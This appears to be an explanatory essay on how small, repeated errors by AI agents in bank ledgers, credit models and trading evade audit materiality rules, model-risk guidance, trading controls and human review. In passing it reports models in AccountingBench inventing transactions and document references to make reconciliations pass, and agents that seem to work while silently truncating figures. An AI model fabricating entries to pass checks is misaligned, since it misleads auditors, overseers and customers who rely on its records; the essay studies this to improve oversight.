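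It is also a warning sign if management responds to the auditor's list of misstatements with new entries that happen to offset them. The auditor must then find out why nobody had identified the underlying errors earlier. If a manager asked an agent to "resolve the auditor's differences", the agent might produce such entries, since AccountingBench's models readily invented transactions to pass a check.

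### Twenty dollars a year

When an error repeats every year, auditors and companies have to decide whether to measure one year's error or the accumulated total. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that records a $20 expense each year for a cost it does not owe. After five years, its balance sheet overstates its liabilities by $100.

The rollover method counts only the error that arose in the current year's income statement, which is $20. A company that considers $20 immaterial can therefore leave the error uncorrected year after year. The SEC staff knew of companies where the false balance had grown so large that removing it would have materially distorted profit in the year of the correction. Some of these companies had concluded that the false balance should stay on the balance sheet forever.

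The iron curtain method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100. Its weakness is that it can miss an error caused by the correction itself. Removing the liability in year five reduces that year's expense by $100, but only $20 of this belongs to year five. Expense is therefore $80 too low, which the method does not treat as an error because the balance sheet is now correct.

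| Situation | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| The $20 error is in its fifth year and uncorrected | $20 | $100 |
| The company removes the whole $100 in year five | $80 | $0 |
| The company booked $110 of revenue a year early last year, and $50 this year | $60 | $50 |

In the last case, this year's revenue is missing the $110 that the company wrongly booked in an earlier year but includes $50 that belongs to next year, so it is $60 too low. Customers' debts on the balance sheet are $50 too high.

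Because each method misses something, the SEC staff expects companies to use both and to correct their accounts if either shows a material error. If an $80 distortion in year five would be material, the company has to correct the earlier years' figures instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It can do this the next time it publishes those figures, without amending its old reports.

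For the bank with the truncating agent, the rollover method measures an error of $1.25 million every year. If the bank never pays customers the missing interest, the error under the iron curtain method reaches $5 million by the end of the fourth year, which is the materiality level. The iron curtain method does not add up every repeated error, however. For example, when Claude booked a hosting bill as a software subscription in AccountingBench, the mistake affected only the income statement and left nothing on the balance sheet to accumulate.

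ISA 450 is more permissive here. It requires auditors to consider uncorrected errors from earlier years, but it allows different ways of measuring them and emphasises using the same one consistently. In principle, an auditor could therefore use the rollover method alone.

### Small misstatements made on purpose

Many companies and auditors have treated any misstatement below 5 percent as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, the SEC staff accepted this threshold only as a first step and listed circumstances that can make a smaller misstatement material. One is that the item can be measured precisely. Interest on a deposit has a single correct amount, so an error of $1.25 million there is more likely to be material than a difference of the same size in an estimate of loan losses.

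The staff also said that a company may not misstate its accounts on purpose, even by immaterial amounts. The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", and this requirement does not depend on materiality. Reasonable detail means the level of detail and assurance that prudent officials would want in their own affairs.

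The SEC's staff considers the size of a small misstatement, how it arose, the cost of correcting it and how clear the accounting rule is when deciding whether a company can reasonably leave it in its books. Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, observed that companies ordinarily should not spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. The staff is strict about small misstatements that senior managers direct or knowingly tolerate to manage earnings, such as adjustments that rounded earnings per share up to the next penny.

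Under SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, insignificant misstatements from systems or recurring processes in the normal course of business generally do not put a company in breach. An agent's truncation seems to fit this description until somebody notices it. After that, the bank would have a weaker excuse for leaving it, because the repair may take one line of code, and the SEC staff thinks that failing to correct a misstatement is unlikely to be reasonable when the correction costs little.

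People can face criminal penalties for knowingly falsifying records, or for knowingly circumventing or failing to implement internal accounting controls. If a deliberate misstatement breaks the books-and-records law, the auditor must make sure the board's audit committee knows about it, even if the amount is immaterial. Bulletins 99 and 108, though, are interpretations by SEC staff, not SEC rules.

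### Whose intent counts?

These rules depend heavily on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an agent. AS 2810 divides misstatements into errors, which are unintentional, and fraud, which is intentional. An accountant who invents a $4.17 expense to make the ledger match the bank statement has acted intentionally. If a conventional program posts the same entry because of a bug, most people would call it an error. If an agent posts the entry after writing a plan to find a transaction that fills the gap, the misstatement is somewhere between error and fraud.

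The agent's entry could reasonably be called an error, because an agent has no legal personality and no bonus to protect, and an accusation of fraud would need a person to accuse. But like the accountant's entry, it makes a check pass by means of a false record. The auditor might even find better evidence of purpose in the agent's log than an accountant would leave behind, though judging by the vending-machine study, such evidence may be rare.

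The auditor could reasonably start with the people around the agent. If a manager knew about the plug entries and left them in place, the existing rules can address that manager's intent. The PCAOB's factors for judging small misstatements also include whether a misstatement results from management's continued unwillingness to correct weaknesses in financial reporting. That could cover a bank that keeps using an agent after learning that it invents transactions. The difficult case is an undisclosed deviation that nobody at the bank knew about or had reason to expect.

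The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to tell the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud, material or not, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in internal control. An AI agent is not an employee, so on a plain reading, a plug entry that would trigger this duty if an accountant made it might not do so if an agent did.

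If a misstatement might be intentional and its effect could be material or is hard to determine, the auditor must gather more evidence about whether fraud occurred, reconsider the integrity of the people involved, and consider what the misstatement implies for the rest of the audit. That last step is worth taking with an agent however the auditor classifies its behaviour, because an agent that has invented one document reference may have invented others. AS 2810 partly supports this. Its list of matters that can affect the assessment of fraud risk includes unsupported transactions, last-minute adjustments and a company's inability to show that it tested changes to its programs. An auditor can observe all of these without deciding what the agent intended.

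### Errors that an audit need not find

Most of the rules described so far apply only after someone has identified an error. The SEC staff acknowledged in Bulletin 99 that auditors do not have to plan their work to detect immaterial misstatements, and the $1.25 million in the example is immaterial.

By the fourth year the accumulated error is material, but it may be no easier to detect. Suppose the auditor predicts the bank's yearly interest expense at about $35 million and investigates only differences above $3.5 million. The ledger is $1.25 million short of the prediction each year, so the auditor never investigates. Asking customers to confirm their balances would probably not help either, because they would compare the bank's figure with a statement from the same ledger. Recalculating a single account's interest to the cent would expose the error, but the auditor might see little reason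 to do so when the total looks right.

The main reply to this objection is that companies must report weak controls even when no large error has occurred. Managers of US public companies assess their internal control over financial reporting every year, and auditors of the larger companies give their own opinion on it. A material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The company must disclose a material weakness publicly and report a less severe problem, called a significant deficiency, to its audit committee.

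This test is based on what could go wrong, and nobody has to establish intent. A bank that lets an agent post interest with no independent recalculation could therefore have a material weakness even if every posting so far has been correct. Control failure is probably the most workable of the three classifications for undisclosed deviations. It also places responsibility on the managers who gave the agent access to the ledger.

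But somebody still has to recognise that the control is weak. A daily comparison between the customer statements and the ledger can run on time for years, with a manager's signature on every report, and never detect truncation. An auditor who tests only that the comparison took place will find nothing wrong. The bank might also argue that a half-cent error could never become material, and the auditor would need to calculate how the errors add up to show otherwise.

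### What regulators have said and changed since 2025

In the United States, new requirements for auditors who use software to analyse electronic data apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for most companies. The PCAOB adopted them in June 2024, according to its *Staff Guidance*. One part, for which PCAOB (2025) published worked examples, concerns electronic information that comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through it. This part could matter a good deal for agents. If the same agent downloads the bank statement, reformats it and reconciles the ledger to it, the record the auditor sees may no longer be independent.

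None of this deals directly with a client's agents. In November 2025 Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said the board had fallen behind on technology (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). In May 2026 commenters urged the board, which had new leadership, in dozens of public letters to put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

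The PCAOB's agenda as of November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes staff guidance on how companies use "super intelligence" in financial reporting and how auditors use it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The PCAOB is also considering changes to its fraud standard, which deals with intentional acts, partly in response to new technology. That project would be a natural place to settle how auditors should treat an agent's false entries, but the staff is still reviewing comments and drawing up a plan.

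The board's staff is now also considering guidance on the clearly trivial threshold. FEI Daily's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment* reports that a committee of finance executives had asked the board to amend the standard or clarify how auditors should apply the term. If the guidance led auditors to set higher amounts, they would spend less time on harmless differences, but they would also leave more small errors in the same direction off the list they collect.

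Earlier, in March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which names "amplification risk" as one of the dangers of AI systems with several components. This is the risk that one component introduces an error or bias that is insignificant on its own, and later processing magnifies it until the final output is seriously wrong. The FRC suggests placing reviews at the right points, removing unnecessary steps and using fixed rules to check outputs. However, the guidance is for audit firms' own tools, so it does not cover a bank's posting agent.

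The FRC also points out that an AI tool may examine every item in an account but provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional audit work. That could still be a better way to detect a small bias in judgements. A rough check of 50,000 bond prices might reveal a bias that a careful check of 50 would miss, provided the tool doesn't have the same bias.

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid on AI for financial auditors. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), auditors should find out at the start of their work how heavily the client's accounts depend on AI. The practice aid also discusses how AI differs from standard automation. That difference affects how much testing is enough. Auditors often test an automated control only once, because a conventional program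 will treat the next identical invoice the same way unless someone changes the code. An AI agent might treat it differently, so the auditor would need to test a sample of the agent's decisions, and probably a new sample whenever the client changes the underlying model.

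## Do the rules on model risk and algorithmic trading cover AI agents?

Many of the figures that auditors examine come from models, and US bank supervisors have separate guidance on how banks should test those models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover AI agents.

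### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, such as a value-at-risk calculation or a credit score.

The agencies expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. They generally wanted models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in the result. They also wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who could get a model changed. Banks had to compare a model's outputs with what actually happened, and to manage model risk in aggregate as well as for each model.

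Independent validation is the most likely of these to reveal a small persistent bias, such as the one in risk code that assumes 260 trading days a year instead of 252. But the validator has to recalculate the figures, not just read the model's documentation.

Comparing outputs with outcomes is a weak test for a small bias when outcomes are noisy. Banks back-test value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceed it. If losses should exceed it on 1 percent of days and returns follow a normal distribution, the 260-day error raises that to about 1.1 percent, or one extra day every four years. Detecting the difference with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power would take about 88,000 trading days, or roughly 350 years. By contrast, if the value-at-risk figure were half its proper size, losses would exceed it about 30 days a year.

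The inventory and the aggregate view help mainly after someone finds an error, because they show which other models share the same code or assumption. Effective challenge depends on who is asked to do it. JPMorgan's investment office adopted its faulty value-at-risk model nine months after SR 11-7 came out, and the model's designer worked for the traders. Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg were investment managers, so this banking guidance did not apply to them.

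### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can also matter to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

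SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how far they could depart from it, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The memo also notes that the agencies dropped the annual review and cut most of the detail on keeping validators independent.

The new text keeps the idea most relevant to a small bias, that validation may uncover "persistent deviations" outside the bank's performance thresholds. In that case a change to the model "may be warranted", where the 2011 wording was "is warranted". Under either version, a deviation counts only if it is outside the threshold. If a bank investigates only when losses differ from the forecast by more than 10 percent, a forecast that is 2.5 percent too low every year will not trigger an investigation,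 however long the error persists. A bank could close this gap by also limiting the cumulative difference.

SR 26-2 also says that sound practice includes assessing risk in aggregate, including the risk from models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods. This assessment should catch, for example, a faulty routine that ten models share.

Two exclusions limit what the guidance covers. The definition of a model now requires a "complex" method and leaves out simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The list of theories no longer includes the word "mathematical". A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, remain in scope. The same footnote says a bank's general risk management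 and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

### One rounding routine under both texts

Suppose a bank asks an agent to tidy the code of its credit risk model, which estimates losses by multiplying each borrower's probability of default by the amount the bank would lose. The agent adds a routine that cuts each probability to one decimal place, so 1.27 percent becomes 1.2. The average probability falls by about 0.05 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan book where the bank loses 40 percent of each defaulted loan, expected losses come out about $2 million too low. If the correct figure is $80 million, the error is 2.5 percent.

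| What needs review | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The credit model, including the new routine | An independent validator, with a review at least once a year | An expert with "sufficient independence", mainly at banks above $30 billion and at no fixed interval |
| The same routine in a separate tool that only does arithmetic | Arguably a validator, if the tool feeds the model | Nobody under this guidance if the tool stands alone, so ordinary software controls apply |
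| The agent that wrote the routine | Probably not a model, because it produces code rather than estimates, but still subject to a "rigorous control process" | Expressly out of scope, so the bank decides who reviews it |

Under both texts, then, a validator at a large bank should review the credit model. The rounding is simple arithmetic, but it is part of a complex model, and validation covers the model's construction. The texts differ on when validation happens. Under SR 26-2, its frequency depends partly on the scope of the changes, and a developer could easily describe this one as a formatting fix that needs no new validation. The annual review in SR 11-7 would at least have given someone another chance to check the model.

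The 2026 text would usually not apply to a bank with $20 billion in assets, so the remaining checks on the agent would be the manager of the team that uses it and whatever testing the bank requires for software.

The change affects an agent that posts interest to a ledger less than it might seem. A day's interest is an exact amount, not an estimate, so the posting program was probably never a model, although Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers point out that the old definition could be read to cover a wide range of quantitative tools. Half-cent errors in a ledger have always fallen mainly under accounting controls.

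### The case for leaving agents out, and against

The agencies gave the pace of change as their reason. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this as a sign that definitive guidance would be impractical, but stresses that banks still have to deal with the risks. The wider revision also had a deregulatory aim. The OCC (2026) referred in its announcement to its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to base examinations on risk.

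Agents are also harder to validate than credit scores, because their answers can vary and their underlying models can change. Validators of a credit score can hold the model fixed, run it on old data and compare its forecasts with known defaults. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

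It criticizes the agencies for removing one framework without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, it is harder to say who is responsible for an error that passes through all of them. For example, one agent might truncate an interest rate, the next might multiply by it correctly, and a third might post the result correctly. A check on either of the last two agents would find nothing wrong.

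Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. In a related dispute, regulators recently raised the threshold for criticising banks, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objected that this could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. By contrast, Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools without new rules.

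For small errors, SR 26-2's exclusion of arithmetic may matter more than its exclusion of agents. Validators can still test a risk model that an agent has edited, but a program that truncates payments falls outside the guidance even if a human wrote it. That boundary is reasonable for guidance about models, because a bank can check arithmetic by recomputing it exactly. But it means that model validators are the wrong team to rely on for finding such errors.

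### What supervisors have done since April

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, noted that there was still no published timetable in early August. The request appears not to have been published by early December. Supervisors have instead questioned banks directly and written material for their own examiners.

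By June the Fed and the OCC were raising AI in every routine bank examination, Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz, citing Reuters. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not mandated specific practices. CIMCON lists three common concerns: whether an AI system can reach data it should not see, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether outside suppliers meet the bank's standards. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, 72 percent named shutdown procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. CIMCON treats this as evidence that 72 percent of banks could not confidently do these things. The survey does not support a claim that strong, because even a well-prepared bank has a least-prepared area.

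*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. By October, Anand and colleagues report, federal regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese AI technology or used agents in cyber defence, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Most of these questions concern an agent that exceeds its limits or brings down a system. A bank could answer all of them well and still have an agent that truncates interest every night, because the agent would appear to be working and nobody would shut it down.

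The most detailed US document so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November. Its title uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. The framework covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and they do not have to use it to assess themselves.

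Under the framework, controls can become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible and would treat an agent with access to the ledger as riskier than a chatbot.

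It could also lead a bank to underrate a repeated small error. A wrong interest posting costs the customer less than a cent and is easy to reverse, so a bank that judges the consequences one posting at a time would put the agent in a low tier. Over a year of postings, the same fault costs $1.25 million. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people supervise an agent, which suggests judging the error by its yearly total. But the OCC also says that the framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk across the bank. If ten departments each have an agent with the same rounding fault, the bank could assess each agent separately and rate the problem as minor every time.

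The framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Averaging errors with their signs kept can reveal a bias, but if the bank tracks only the share of tasks completed, an agent that truncates figures will score 100 percent. Some model risk principles "may be instructive" for agents too, according to the law firm's summary, so a bank that still follows the 2011 routine of inventory, validation and challenge would be well placed for an examination.

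### Other countries

The UK and Canada define "model" more broadly. Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. An agent that classifies invoices could therefore count as a model, although the statement was not written with agents in mind. The statement also tells banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions, even if these are not models. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so many smaller banks fall outside it.

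Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods in its final guideline E-23. The guideline covers federally regulated banks and insurers of all sizes. A model's autonomy can raise its risk rating.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025 by proposing guidelines on AI risk that expressly include generative AI and agents and would apply to all financial institutions. Firms would have to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and assess how much each use matters.

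The European Union has no single equivalent. Its AI Act regulates particular uses, so an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness faces the strict rules for high-risk systems, while one that posts interest to accounts generally does not. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more relevant to rounding errors. It requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, whether or not the changed code is a model and regardless of who wrote it.

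| Place | Are agents covered? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| United States (SR 26-2) | No, apart from general risk management | April 2026 |
| United Kingdom (SS1/23) | Not by name, but the definition can include them | May 2024 |
| Canada (E-23) | Yes, where they meet the definition of a model | May 2027 |
| Singapore (proposed guidelines) | Yes, by name | 12 months after the final version, as proposed |
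| European Union (AI Act) | Only for listed uses, such as credit scoring of individuals | Originally August 2026 for high-risk uses; in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 |
| European Union (DORA) | Yes, as part of a firm's computer systems | January 2025 |

The credit model's rounding routine would therefore need testing and approval at an EU bank of almost any size, whereas a US bank with $20 billion in assets has more freedom to decide whether to require them. But the EU requirement helps only if the test can detect the error, and an agent that writes its own test may repeat the error in it.

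### Why trading controls miss small losses

Trading rules cover agents more clearly than the model risk guidance does. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or give clients that access, no matter what generates the orders. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply when a computer decides details such as the price, timing or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. That definition would cover most trading agents.

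These rules are designed to stop sudden, large failures rather than a gradual build-up of small errors. In August 2012, old code at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed a credit or capital limit, are far outside a sensible price or size, or look like duplicates.

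The agent from the earlier example, which overpays by $10 on each $1 million order for shares, would pass all these checks. If the broker blocks any purchase more than 1 percent above the market price, the agent could overpay by up to $10,000, a thousand times its actual error. A limit tight enough to catch a $10 overpayment would block most legitimate orders, because prices normally move by far more than that while an order is filled.

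A limit on total losses works better in principle, since the $10 errors add up to $100,000 a day over 10,000 orders. But even if the orders were independent, chance alone would typically move the day's total by $200,000 in either direction. The bank would need a daily limit well above that to avoid constant false alarms, and the count would reset each morning. At $100,000 a day, the agent would take about 18 years to lose as much as Knight did in one morning.

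The EU rules, RTS 6, limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages a firm can send. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These measures protect other traders from a malfunctioning algorithm. A firm that steadily pays slightly too much does not disrupt the market, and the people on the other side of its trades benefit.

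Two parts of RTS 6 look more promising. Firms must compare their own trading records with those of exchanges and brokers. This finds missing trades, but not trades made at slightly high prices, because both sets of records will show the same price. Firms must also test algorithms before use and after substantial updates, and assess them every year. The yearly assessment could include a test for bias, although the rules do not specifically require one.

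The duty of best execution comes closest to addressing small, steady losses. It requires brokers to seek the best available terms for their clients, and US brokers that do not review each order individually must review the quality of their executions at least every quarter. An agent that handles 10,000 orders a day produces about 630,000 in a quarter, enough to detect an average overpayment of 0.1 basis points under the favourable assumptions used earlier. An agent that handles 500 a day produces about 31,500, and the same test could reliably detect an average overpayment only if it were at least about 0.33 basis points. The duty is owed to clients, so it does not require a bank to review trades made with its own money.

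## Who finds such errors, and who has a reason to look?

A bank that trades with its own money has a reason to check whether an agent is overpaying, even if no rule requires it, because the bank bears the loss. The reason is weaker when the error costs somebody else money. There seem to be no statistics on how small unflagged errors are found, so the closest evidence is about fraud.

### How fraud comes to light

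*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), based on a regular survey of members by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases they investigated in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, internal audit 15 percent, management review 13 percent, account reconciliation 5 percent and external audit no more than 3 percent. Customers sent about a fifth of the tips, so they exposed roughly one fraud in eleven.

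The typical fraud lasted 12 months. Frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 8 months for those found through reconciliation and 7 for those found through automated monitoring. ACFE takes this as evidence that actively looking for fraud finds it sooner. That is plausible, although the frauds that reconciliation can reveal may be easier to find.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much bigger cases, 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The researchers explain this pattern by how hard it is for each group to find out about a fraud and what it gains by speaking up. Employees often learn about a fraud through their normal work, while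 outsiders have to search for it. Groups with access to inside information were more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave larger cases more weight. They conclude that the difficulty of gathering information is a serious barrier only in smaller cases, which suggests that outsiders are unlikely to find rounding errors.

People who expose fraud usually gain little from it. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client. Healthcare was an exception, because people who report fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

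These percentages are an imperfect guide to an agent's small errors. A tip requires somebody who knows about the problem. In a fraud, at least the fraudster knows from the start, but nobody may know about an agent's error. In ACFE's cases, 84 percent of fraudsters also showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means. An agent that truncates interest does not show signs of this kind.

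The cases are also too large to represent small errors. The median loss in the 2026 survey was $104,000, and Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that settled for less than $3 million. Both studies include only cases that somebody found, so they cannot show how likely an auditor or customer is to find a given error. The evidence on incentives probably applies to small agent errors better than the percentages do.

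### Who could notice an agent's bias

| Who | What they see | How often | Do they gain or lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Entries, exceptions and the agent's own summaries | Daily | Usually neither, but an error they find means more work |
| Risk staff | Models, limits and totals | Daily for limits, less often for models | Usually neither |
| Internal auditors | Any record they ask for | Every year or few years for a given process | Neither, and finding errors is their job |
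| External auditors | Samples, totals and controls | Mostly once a year | Neither directly, but the client pays their fee |
| Customers | Their own statements | Monthly, if they read them | They lose when the error favours the bank |
| Counterparties | Their own records of the same trades | Often daily | They gain what the bank loses, and the reverse |
| Supervisors | Reports, and records they request | Continuously at the largest banks, periodically at others | Neither |

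Counterparties are in the best position to object to an error that favours the bank. They keep independent records, compare them often and lose what the bank gains, which is why JPMorgan's counterparties noticed its favourable valuations within weeks. They have no such reason to report an error in their own favour.

Depositors also lose what the bank gains, but they have neither separate records nor much at stake. In the first example, with 5,000 accounts, truncation costs each customer about $1.83 a year, which is too little to justify recalculating a year of daily interest. Together the customers lose about $9,000, easily enough to pay one person to check, but no single customer has a reason to hire that person.

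If the agent instead overpaid every customer by the same amount, the bank alone would lose the whole $9,000, and it has the records and employs people to look for losses. It might still take a while to notice such a small sum, but there would be a discrepancy in someone's budget.

This difference can make an agent's surviving errors look biased even if its original errors were not. Suppose an agent makes 100 small errors in a year, 50 that cost the bank money and 50 that cost its customers money. The bank finds 40 of the errors that hurt it, while customers report only 10 of those that hurt them. Of the 50 errors that remain, 40 favour the bank. An investigator who found them might well suspect that somebody had designed the agent to overcharge customers.

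Dyck and colleagues suggest extending healthcare-style rewards to corporate fraud in general. That would do little to expose small errors, since a reward of 15 to 30 percent of $9,000 is $1,350 to $2,700, hardly worth risking a job for. It would be cheaper for a bank to give its own staff credit for every error they find, including those in the bank's favour.

### A person in the loop

Many banks rely on a "human in the loop", a person who approves an agent's output before it takes effect. The main psychological objection is that this person may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking for errors when the machine raises no alarm.

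In a flight simulation that the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, some participants had a computer aid that usually told them when to respond to an event. When the aid missed an event, they caught it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without the aid. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying mammograms and told them the suggestions came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

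Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool among other objects in a series of images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. None of these experiments involved a ledger, and the errors they used were visible to anyone who looked properly, unlike a truncated interest posting.

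Higher volume also leaves less time for each decision. A reviewer who checks 500 entries in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, but one who must approve 20,000 has 1.4 seconds. If the agent gets 0.5 percent of entries wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread will still be right 99.5 percent of the time, and so will get very little feedback about having stopped paying attention.

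*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also thought reviewing individual outputs was inadequate and wanted people to take responsibility for the whole process. Firms had raised similar concerns at the Bank of England's roundtables, where participants said that agents challenged the whole concept of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained.

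The officials' argument is stronger for small errors than it may sound, because a day's total can reveal truncation that isn't visible in any single posting. But "responsibility for the whole process" does little to catch such errors unless somebody produces that total and an independent figure to compare it with.

A June 2026 consultation report by the FSB describes several forms of human oversight besides approval of every decision. Most of them depend on a visible sign of trouble. A person may step in when the agent reports low confidence, but truncating a figure wouldn't lower its confidence. Customers may appeal against a decision, but only if they know that something is wrong. Requiring a second approval for transactions above a certain value won't catch errors of a few pennies, and staff won't shut down an agent that seems to be working. The most suitable form is to have people respond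 to alerts from an automated monitor, provided the monitor tests for bias.

The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. But a good agent's recommendations should nearly always be approved. If 0.5 percent of entries are wrong and a reviewer sees 500 a day, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to reject on about 8 percent of days. Over a five-day week, or 2,500 entries, the chance of there being no errors is about four in a million. A full week of approvals would therefore be good evidence that the reviewer isn't checking, if the bank knew the error rate. It usually doesn't, so planting errors is a better way to test reviewers.

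There is still a good case for keeping people involved, because they can telephone a supplier, remember that a branch closed last month or ask why a payment exists. The owner of the personal-assistant system described earlier caught about 70 percent of its silent failures by reading the output. People also make different mistakes from language models, so they are valuable as a second check. The FSB says that effective reviewers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A person who investigates 20 alarms and reads 50 difficult entries a day could have all three, while the person with 1.4 seconds per entry has the authority but little ability or incentive.

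### A second model as reviewer

A 2026 benchmark suggests caution about having one agent check another, even though a language model doesn't get bored. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, which tests how well models find errors in more than 900 financial documents from 2025. The documents cover nine kinds of real financial work, and the tasks have three levels of complexity. The models, which included GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, struggled, especially at the highest level. Extra training on the task significantly improved the weaker ones. The models tested are small or old by now, so the results are weak evidence about the best reviewer a bank could use today.

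Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested eight models on material from 84 SEC enforcement cases. The models had three tasks:

| Task | Items | Best score | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge management's explanation of a result, given the original and corrected figures | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge whether a passage from a company's report is misleading | 294 | 24.5% | 4.1% |
| Sort a description of misconduct into one of five types | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% |

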